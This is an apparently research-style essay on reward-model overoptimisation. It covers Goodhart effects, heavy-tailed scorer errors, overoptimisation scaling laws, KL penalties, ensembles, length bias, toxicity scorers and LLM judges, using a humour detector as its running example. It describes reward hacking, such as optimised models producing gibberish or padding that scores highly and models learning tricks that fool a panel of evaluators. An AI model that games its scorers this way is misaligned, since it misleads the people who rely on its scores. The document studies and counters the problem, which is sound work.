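An experimenter could check a joke detector by asking people to rate a few hundred ordinary replies and correlating their ratings with its scores. A correlation of 0.5 would be quite good for humour. Alignment then makes high-scoring replies more common, and some of these may be of a kind that was rare in the sample, so the correlation may not hold for them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several earlier evaluations that make a similar distinction between a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test and the performance of a language model trained with it.

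### The score as value plus error

For any reply, we can write the score as

U = V + X,

where V is the value, such as how funny people would find the reply, and X is the error. This assumes nothing yet, because X is simply whatever is left over.

In the simplest case, V and X are independent and both follow a bell curve. If V has a variance of 1 and X a variance of 3, the score has a variance of 4, and its correlation with the value is 1/√4, or 0.5.

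It is easier to continue with a standardised score S, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation, the standardised value is ρS plus a part unrelated to S. The optimal aligned model multiplies each reply's probability by exp(λS), which changes the bell curve for S as follows:

exp(−s²/2) · exp(λs) ∝ exp(−(s − λ)²/2).

The result is the same curve moved to the right by λ. The average score therefore rises by λ and the average value by ρλ. The KL divergence is the average of λS − λ²/2 under the new distribution, which is λ² − λ²/2 = λ²/2.

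When ρ is 0.5 and λ is 2, exponential weighting raises the score by two standard deviations and the value by one, with a KL divergence of 2 nats. Best-of-16 raises the score by about 1.77 standard deviations, the average maximum of 16 draws from a bell curve, and the value by about 0.88. Its KL divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, slightly more than the 1.56 nats for exponential weighting with the same rise in score.

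In this case, only half of the apparent improvement is real, but more optimisation always brings more value. An experimenter who knew ρ could correct the reported gain by halving it.

### Mistakes too rare to affect the correlation

Now suppose that one reply in 10,000 is gibberish with a score 6 standard deviations above average and a value 2 standard deviations below average. All other replies behave as before. The correlation between score and value falls only from 0.500 to 0.498, and a test sample of 1,000 replies has a 90 per cent chance of containing no gibberish. The table shows the results when a program picks the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets.

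| Replies to choose from | Chance that at least one is gibberish | Average score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.54 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.50 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.21 | −0.56 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 6.00 | −2.00 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the value peaks and then falls below its starting point. This is overoptimisation, and it happens even though the scorer is as accurate as before on 9,999 replies in 10,000. Choosing from 16 candidates is safe here because it can make the gibberish at most 16 times as common, whereas fine-tuning has no such limit.

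### Heavy-tailed errors

Another kind of failure comes from errors that are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. It exceeds 1,000 one time in a billion, and when it does, it averages 1,500.

Suppose an aligned model produces such replies one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the base model. The average score rises by about 1.5 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats because so few replies have changed. If the model instead produces replies whose error is above a million, one time in a million, the score rises by the same amount with a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. In the bell-curve case, a rise of 1.5 standard deviations always requires 1.1 nats. The average value barely changes in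 the heavy-tailed example, since nearly all the replies are ones the base model would have written.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors make the score heavy-tailed while the value is light-tailed, some models reach an arbitrarily high average score while their KL divergence and their gain in value both shrink to zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the value are light-tailed and independent, and the value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the value without limit.

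Under the theorem on heavy tails, such models exist, but training may not find them. To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha. The scores roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of replies would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so heavier tails could still exist elsewhere.

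A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, which rules out this kind of failure but not the one in the table, where no score needs to be higher than about 6. For scores between 0 and 1, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many replies score close to the maximum. A joke detector that rates most ordinary replies as humorous has a heavy tail in this sense, and the problem is that it can't tell the best replies apart.

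### The overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so the OpenAI team replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model scored pairs of replies, and the higher-scoring reply in each pair was labelled as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the real improvement.

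The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

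The bell-curve model explains the first part of these formulas. It predicts a gain of ρ√2 · d, which is a straight line with β = 0. Independent bell-curve errors can therefore make the line less steep but can't bend it downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. A larger proxy had a smaller β, so its gold score began to fall later.

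The fall seems at odds with the finding that reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in these experiments depended on the value, as with the gibberish above, which is bad but scores highly. In their own example, the error has a variance of 4 for replies of middling value and is zero for very good and very bad ones, and the correlation between score and value is about 0.52. As the required score rises, nearly all the replies that reach it come from the middling group. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual gain in value as zero, but it should be one standard deviation, because these replies come from the top edge of that group. Either way, value stops rising, whereas with independent errors it would keep rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also finds that the outcome depends on how the error is related to the goal as well as how heavy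 the error's tail is.

Later work mostly confirms the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Win rates judged by GPT-4 still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and adds that an evaluator that reasons better is not necessarily harder to exploit.

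Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of training data, beyond the fact that fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught a reward model almost nothing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

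where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that would suit a given prompt. The limit from K is the familiar one, since a perfect scorer in the bell-curve model gains exactly √(2K) standard deviations. The limit from M is new. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons don't contain enough information to make further optimisation worthwhile.

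Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, but √M fitted much worse, at 0.803. A tenfold increase in comparisons therefore brings a modest improvement, and the next tenfold increase brings slightly less. They used selection and reweighting rather than fine-tuning, and did not use human judgements.

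The gold model is also the main weakness of Gao's design. It is only a stand-in for human judgement, so the curves don't show mistakes that the gold and proxy models share. If both prefer long answers, the gold score will rise as answers get longer, and nobody will notice a problem.

### What *MAP*'s robustness theorem requires

If no scorer error exceeds δ, the robustness theorem in *MAP* limits how far the errors can move the aligned model. Wang and colleagues also bound the change in the weights by δ/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the scores' covariance matrix.

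The important quantity is δ, the largest error on any reply that the base model can produce, however improbable. In the gibberish example, δ is at least 8, even though only 1 reply in 10,000 is gibberish. The *MAP* experiments let the model choose among 50 tokens at each of up to 50 steps, so δ is the largest error across about 10⁸⁵ possible replies.

A classifier gives no such guarantee, because its training does not penalise a high humour logit for text unlike its examples. The product-review classifier that gave repeated adverbs a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive made a far larger error there than it can have made on most reviews.

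The bound is also loose. Suppose the true rewards go up to 3, λ_min is 0.1 and the scorer's error never exceeds δ = 0.5. The bound on the difference between the two aligned models is then 35 nats, whereas best-of-16 moves a model less than 2 nats from its starting point. A bound of 0.1 nats would require δ to be about 0.0017.

The proof also wrongly treats averages over two differently reweighted sets of replies as averages over the same set. Suppose half the base model's replies truly score 0 and half score 1, the target is 0.9, and the scorer gives them −0.001 and 1.001. The weight is then 2.197 for the true rewards and 2.184 for the scorer, a difference of 0.013, whereas the bound allows 0.011. The excess is tiny, but the missing term grows with the weight. At a weight as large as 16.44, even a slight overestimate makes a reply many times as likely as an equally funny one that is scored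 accurately. Small errors are probably harmless when the weights are also small, but *MAP*'s humour runs don't meet that condition.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty keeps the model near the base model, where the scorer is more reliable. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training converge sooner, so it worked like stopping early. The proxy score was higher for the same gold score, which makes the published result look better without improving the model. They warn that this finding could be sensitive to the training settings.

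With heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty can fail altogether, because making rare, high-error replies more likely adds so little to it. A Rényi divergence of order 2, log Σ p²/p₀, penalises large increases in the probability of rare replies much more heavily. When replies with an error above 1,000 go from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is 0.013 nats and the Rényi divergence is 6.9. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compared the two penalties on constructed heavy-tailed rewards. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then declined as the proxy reward grew, while higher-order Rényi penalties gave a steadier relationship between the two rewards. Rényi penalties are a promising remedy for scores with extreme outliers, but the available evidence suggests that present reward models don't have many.

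Early stopping is effective if the experimenter knows when to stop. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes constrained PPO, a method by Moskovitz and colleagues. The experimenter first trains several models without a KL penalty and plots a gold score against the proxy score to find the proxy score at which each model's gold score stops rising. The final model trains only until its proxy score reaches the lowest of these values.

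Finding that point requires the gold score or human ratings in its place. The average score in the gibberish table rises smoothly from 3.50 to 5.21 as the value collapses, so the score alone wouldn't reveal the turning point. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so an experimenter might be able to find the turning point on a small model and use it for a larger one. But they compared only those two sizes.

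Retraining the reward model during optimisation avoids a fixed stopping point. New human comparisons of the current model's replies would expose the gibberish as soon as it became common. If the total distance d is split into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each and the same constants throughout, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of βd · log k. Returns diminish, since going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. Dhiab's joke detector has never been retrained in this way, and an experimenter who did so could no longer compare results with earlier papers.

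### Several scorers at once

If different scorers make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the error. If four scorers each have the error variance of 3 from the first example, and their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 0.75 and its correlation with the value rises from 0.5 to 0.76. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the average has an error variance of 2.55 and its correlation with the value is only 0.53. Adding hundreds more scorers of the same kind would raise that only to 0.54.

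The evidence fits this arithmetic fairly well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles help reduce overoptimisation in a setting like Gao's, with a gold reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human-annotated preferences instead and found that ensembles failed to prevent several real exploits. An ensemble reduces the errors that come from a finite sample of comparisons, but its members can all share an error that comes from the data or the underlying network.

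*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had a panel of language models evaluate solutions to school maths problems whose answers a program can check. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The trained model had apparently learned tricks that worked on all its evaluators.

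Joke detectors trained on Reddit jokes would probably all score casual text as funny. A panel that combines one joke detector with a model trained on caption ratings and an LLM judge would be better than a panel of only joke detectors, because their errors are less likely to coincide.

### Correcting for length

Reward models often give long replies higher scores. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so a model trained on human comparisons can learn to use length as a sign of quality. Optimisation then pads the replies, making them longer but no better. Gao and colleagues mention that their optimised models sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

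*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tried to imitate a large reward model with a few transparent features, including length, a penalty for repetition and relevance to the question. Padding usually repeats itself or strays from the subject, so the other features should limit how much a model can raise its score through length alone.

A simple correction for length subtracts a fixed amount per word from the score, chosen so that the corrected score no longer correlates with length on ordinary replies. If longer replies really are better, this correction underrates them. It also doesn't correct for any other shortcut. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of DPO and related methods, found that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation,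 and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed less KL divergence, relied on length the most.

The joke detector seems to favour short replies, so it would need a correction in the other direction. If an experimenter adds a humour score to a helpfulness score, the two length biases may partly cancel, but only by luck, and any change in the weights would undo this.

### Adding diversity and coherence scores

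Minimums for diversity, coherence and perplexity, like those in *MAP*, work against exploits that lower one of these scores, such as loops, off-topic replies and garbled text. In the gibberish example, a fluency check that rejected 99 per cent of the gibberish would raise the average value of the best of 10,000 replies from −0.56 to 1.89.

This kind of check was too weak to matter in *MAP*'s combined fine-tuning runs. For the targets at the 70th percentile, coherence had a weight of only 0.02, so its collapse lowered the weighted reward by less than 0.01 points. Humour had a weight of 12.77, so its tiny rise added 1.28 points. The total weighted reward across all six scores rose by about 1.2, so the run succeeded by its training objective.

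The coherence weight was so small because the program had calculated it from the base model's replies. Picking the replies with higher humour scores hardly affected coherence in that sample, so a very small weight was enough to keep coherence at its minimum. Fine-tuning then produced replies unlike any in the pilot sample, but the weights were already fixed. Constrained reinforcement learning can avoid this by adjusting the weights during training, raising the coherence weight for as long as coherence is below its minimum. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) lists methods that combine several reward models in this way among the current defences against reward exploitation.

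Even a strictly enforced minimum on the text metrics has no effect on text that is fluent, varied and on topic. A chatty reply with no joke can pass all three checks and still get a high humour logit, and a needless refusal can pass them and still score well for harmlessness. The stories that ended in wedding parties mostly got there by sensible steps, and adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply barely changes its n-grams or sentence embedding.

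## Testing a scorer against human judgement

Researchers have tested toxicity scorers more thoroughly than scorers for humour or coherence. A toxicity scorer estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. The best known is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 research papers that use or study it. Research on Perspective API includes examples of most of the steps needed to test a humour scorer.

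### Defining the value

Before checking a humour scorer, an experimenter has to decide whether to ask raters if the reply is meant as a joke, if it made them laugh, or if the person who wrote the prompt would welcome it. The answers can differ. If the reply to a question about funeral costs were a bad pun, raters would probably say that it was meant as a joke, but that it didn't make them laugh and the person asking wouldn't welcome it.

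Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. But as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw's instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met either condition. Under those instructions, a rude joke between old friends counts as toxic even though it is unlikely to make anyone leave. One experiment also casts doubt on whether toxic comments generally drive people away, since people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

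The definition should also specify where the score doesn't apply. Some researchers have used Perspective to measure political incivility, which is a different concept from toxicity. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human labels for incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

### Collecting ratings

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes a rating study that other experimenters could copy. The DeepMind team showed raters a prompt and a model's continuation, and asked whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. Raters chose from "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". At least three of the 49 raters judged each text, and there were 300 texts for each version of the model.

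Few of the texts had high toxicity scores, so a random sample would have provided little information about the high-scoring ones. Welbl and colleagues oversampled these texts and used weights to correct for it. For example, if 2 per cent of all texts score high but they make up half the sample, each high-scoring text gets a weight of 0.04 and each of the others a weight of 1.96. The same method would suit a joke detector, but for many models low-scoring replies would be the rare ones and would need to be oversampled instead.

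The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the original model. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so they disagreed about half as much as chance would predict. Welbl and colleagues call this fair agreement, comparable to that in earlier studies of toxicity.

Noise in human ratings lowers every scorer's correlation with them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) that the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.25, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of twelve people's has 0.8. Even a perfect scorer could then correlate at most 0.71 with the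 three-person average and 0.89 with the twelve-person average. A correlation of 0.5 therefore indicates a better scorer with three raters than with twelve.

A check with human raters at the end of an experiment can be fairly small. *DExperts* (2021) introduced a method for steering a model away from toxic text, and crowd workers compared it with four alternatives on 120 prompts. Three workers judged each of the 960 comparisons. Against every alternative, they more often chose the *DExperts* text as the less toxic one. An alignment experiment on humour could use the same design with the question "Which reply is funnier?"

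### Ratings before and after optimisation

Welbl and colleagues used several methods to make a language model less toxic. One was to remove training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left only 22 per cent of the documents. Another method was to generate up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate classifier rated as safe. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5.

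| Method | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 17% | 41% |
| Selection among continuations | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

The human ratings showed that much of this improvement was real. Methods with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average toxicity in the human ratings too, so the scorer was useful for ranking methods.

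After strong detoxification, the scorer was much less useful for identifying the toxic texts that remained. Raters judged that most texts with scores above 0.75 were not toxic, and many of these simply mentioned an identity. With the strictest data filtering, 30 per cent of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Part of the reason may be that toxic texts had become rare, a problem that also affects joke detectors when few replies are funny. If a scorer flags 80 per cent of toxic texts and 2 per cent of the rest, and detoxification reduces the share of toxic texts from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the share of flagged texts that are toxic falls from 82 to 17 per cent.

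Optimising for humour can also raise the detector's error rate, if the model learns to write unfunny replies that the detector flags as funny. Ratings of the base model's replies alone can't reveal this, so raters need to judge replies from both the base model and the optimised model, in random order and without knowing which model wrote them.

### Correcting the share of flagged replies

If raters have established how often a classifier makes mistakes, an experimenter can use the error rates to estimate how many replies are really funny. The sensitivity is the share of funny replies that the classifier flags, and the specificity is the share of unfunny replies that it doesn't flag. If a share t of the replies is funny, the classifier flags

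observed share = t · sensitivity + (1 − t) · (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a joke detector flags 90 per cent of an aligned model's replies. If it misclassifies 5 per cent of funny replies and 5 per cent of unfunny ones, the true share of funny replies is (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 94 per cent. But if the model has learnt to write chatty replies that the detector wrongly flags as jokes, the detector might correctly reject only 20 per cent of unfunny replies (its specificity). If it also catches 98 per cent of funny ones (its sensitivity), the true share is (0.90 + 0.20 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.20 − 1), or 56 per cent.

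This can reverse the result of an experiment. If the detector flagged 70 per cent of the base model's replies, but missed 5 per cent of the funny ones and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, then 72 per cent were funny. In that case, the flagged share rose from 70 to 90 per cent during alignment while the funny share fell from 72 to 56 per cent.

The correction becomes unreliable when the specificity is this low. If the specificity estimate of 20 per cent comes from 100 unfunny replies, its margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The true share of funny replies would be 20 per cent if the specificity were 12 per cent, and 69 per cent if it were 28 per cent. To find 100 unfunny replies, raters would have to judge about 225 replies by the aligned model, and those ratings alone would give the share of funny replies to within about 7 points. With a poor scorer, it is better to use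 the ratings directly. The formula is most useful with an accurate scorer, because a few hundred ratings can then correct the scorer's results for many thousands of replies.

### Comparing several scorers for several values

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for checking convergent and discriminant validity together. It shows the correlations between measurements of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

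Researchers in many fields still use the matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists the main criteria for reading it. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should have a clear positive correlation. This correlation should be higher than any correlation between different traits, whether they are measured by the same method or by different ones. If one method gives similar scores for two different traits, the scores may depend more on the method than on either trait.

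Xiao and colleagues applied the matrix to SummEval, a dataset of 1,700 news summaries written by 17 language models. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The traits are these four qualities, and the methods are the three experts. The table shows part of the matrix, with reliabilities on the diagonal and correlations between the models' average ratings elsewhere.

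| | Coherence, expert 1 | Coherence, expert 2 | Relevance, expert 1 | Relevance, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, expert 1 | 0.96 | | | |
| Coherence, expert 2 | 0.79 | 0.98 | | |
| Relevance, expert 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 | |
| Relevance, expert 2 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The two experts agreed well on coherence and on relevance (0.79 for each). But the correlations between coherence and relevance are nearly as high, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts were partly rating the same quality under two names. Alternatively, models that write coherent summaries may also tend to write relevant ones. To tell these explanations apart, the experts would need to rate well-organised summaries that leave out the main news and muddled ones that include it.

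The results for fluency were worse. The first expert's fluency ratings agreed more closely with all three experts' relevance ratings (0.65 to 0.74) than with the other two experts' fluency ratings (0.53 and 0.63). Human ratings therefore need the same check before anyone uses them to judge a scorer.

Most of the correlations needed to test the scorers used in alignment experiments have not been measured. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between humour and helpfulness scores on one set of prompts. If the joke detector's scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with those of a second humour scorer, they would be more strongly related to helpfulness scores than to the other measure of humour. A researcher could check this by scoring the same replies with a model trained on caption ratings and with an LLM judge.

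### Edits that should or should not change the score

A correlation shows whether scores and ratings rise and fall together, but not which features of the text the scorer responds to. An experimenter can test this by editing a text and scoring it again. Some edits should barely change the score, and others should change it a lot.

| Value | Edit that should make little difference | Edit that should change the score |
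|---|---|---|
| Humour | Add "lol" after the joke | Replace the punchline with a literal ending |
| Positiveness | Replace "Liam" with "Omar" | Change "no sign of cancer" to "signs of cancer" |
| Coherence | Replace "doctor" with "physician" throughout | Reverse the steps of a recipe |
| Diversity of opinion in ten essays | Reword one essay | Replace one essay with one that argues the opposite |

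Larson's word-shuffle test belongs in the last column. People should also judge the edited texts, because a literal ending can be funny.

A scorer has to ignore irrelevant edits and respond to relevant ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a judge which always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable under irrelevant edits. They asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of those that should have.

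Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to make them either broader or stronger. For example, a broader version of "the method may improve performance in this basin" would cover all basins, while a stronger version would be "the method substantially and consistently improves performance in this basin". The judges noticed the broader claims more often than the stronger ones, by 12 percentage points. The figures might be quite different for jokes.

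In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), Tanwar and Atanasova trained small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and tested them on pairs of an answer and a refusal. The harmlessness models preferred the refusal 98.7 per cent of the time when refusing was right and 94.2 per cent of the time when answering was right, which is almost the same result as a program that always preferred refusals would get.

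The helpfulness models had the opposite weakness. In one test, they had to choose between a reply that followed the instruction and an appealing reply to a slightly different instruction. They chose correctly only 23 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The study included GPT-2 models, and *MAP* also uses GPT-2 reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the same test would be worth running on those.

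### Names, dialects and what the model stops writing

Toxicity scorers have failed many tests that change only the identity mentioned in a text or the language it is written in. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw found that its Perspective scorer rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that one insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied how such errors affect a language model. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways and tested it on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. Because the two versions of each tweet have the same meaning, a large difference in results must come mostly from the dialect.

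Detoxification raised perplexity more for the African-American English tweets than for the White-aligned English ones. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high for the African-American English tweets. With the strongest setting of a method called GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. Another method doubled the perplexity of ordinary non-toxic tweets but multiplied that of tweets mentioning minority identities by 4.3.

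Xu and colleagues also had crowd workers compare the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. Detoxified models wrote less toxic text than the original, but their continuations were consistently worse for prompts in African-American English and often changed the subject. The researchers trace this to the training labels, because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and because many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. They expect the same problem when controlling sentiment, since sentiment datasets have racial biases too.

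Welbl and colleagues found that the scorer could also exaggerate a difference between dialects. By Perspective's scores, a model trained on filtered data had a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation for prompts in African-American English and a 14 per cent chance for prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both, although they rated only 100 texts per group.

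Ratings of a model's replies can't reveal all the damage an experiment has done. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, raters saw hardly any difference in how comprehensible or grammatical the texts were, but the strictest filtering lowered the model's accuracy on a word-prediction test from 50 to 35 per cent and made its predictions worse, especially for text about women and ethnic minorities. Raters may not notice what a model has stopped writing, because they judge only the text it produces. After an experiment on humour, one could also test whether the model still gives a detailed answer to a medical question.

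### When the scorer changes

Perspective, unlike a joke detector downloaded as a file, can give the same text different scores at different times because Jigsaw has retrained it, often without telling its users.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of these changes by rescoring a popular set of about 100,000 prompts that Perspective had first scored by September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

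The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models partly on scores collected at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. The results changed for 13 models, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model joins a benchmark.

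According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Researchers will then be unable to score new text with it or check old results. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will still be able to compare old results with new scorers.

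They found no available replacement with both fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity. Newer safety models accept a written definition, but researchers then need to record its exact wording as well as the model version.

Researchers often used Perspective both to label training data and to test the models trained on those labels, so a model that had learnt Perspective's mistakes could score well by repeating them. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this by using a separate classifier to select continuations. Held-out reward models serve the same purpose in alignment experiments.

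### LLM judges as a replacement

An LLM judge has clear advantages over a small classifier. It can use a definition of humour, take the prompt into account and recognise a joke that depends on general knowledge. Experimenters can also change the definition without collecting thousands of new examples.

Judges often agree well with people on general quality. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of demanding questions for chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But a judge could get well above chance without understanding the answers. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface features of the replies, and these matched 67 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

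Agreement also depends on the task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025), Anna Bavaresco and colleagues compared the judgements of 11 language models with human annotations in 20 datasets. Agreement varied widely between datasets and between the qualities being judged. They concluded that researchers should check a model against human ratings for the task at hand before relying on it as a judge.

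Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence. Its scores correlated more strongly with experts' ratings of fluency and relevance (0.75 for both) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65). Asking GPT-4 to rate a particular quality didn't make its scores clearly specific to that quality. Newer models may separate these qualities better.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) suggests that people have the same problem. It compared 12 LLM judges with human raters of essays and measured the halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. On one set of essays, the judges' median halo score was 0.19, while the two human raters' scores were 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge had a stronger halo effect than the worse of the two human raters on either set. This is encouraging for anyone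 who wants separate scores for humour, helpfulness and coherence, though results from essays may not apply to jokes.

The order of two replies can also bias a judge's verdict, as can their length, their formatting or information about the author. Some of these biases seem to be shrinking. Chen and colleagues cite a recent audit of 21 judges that found almost no preference for long answers. Experimenters can control for order by presenting each pair in both orders, and for random variation by averaging several runs.

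A bias that several judges share is harder to deal with. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a sensible compromise, in which three leading models from different companies rated all 2,500 texts and people rated 300 of them. The human ratings served as the main standard because the model judges might have similar biases. Comparing the human and model ratings of those 300 texts showed for which traits the model judges were credible.

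For humour, an LLM judge is probably a better choice than a detector trained to separate jokes from other texts. It is still a proxy, though, and its scores need to be checked against human judgement. GPT-4.1, for example, gave generous marks to jokes that their developer didn't find funny.

### When raters disagree about a joke

Most of these procedures treat the average rating as the right answer. Suppose ten people rate two jokes from 1 to 5. All ten give the first joke a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5. Both average 3, although only the second joke was very funny to anyone.

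Raters can disagree because of noise, for example when one is tired or has misread the joke, or because of lasting differences in taste. An experimenter can separate the two by asking the same people to rate the same jokes again a month later. Suppose a person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8, but the ratings of two different people correlate at only 0.3. If everyone uses the scale in the same way, about 30 per cent of the variance comes from some jokes being funnier to people in general, 50 per cent from individual taste and 20 per cent from noise.

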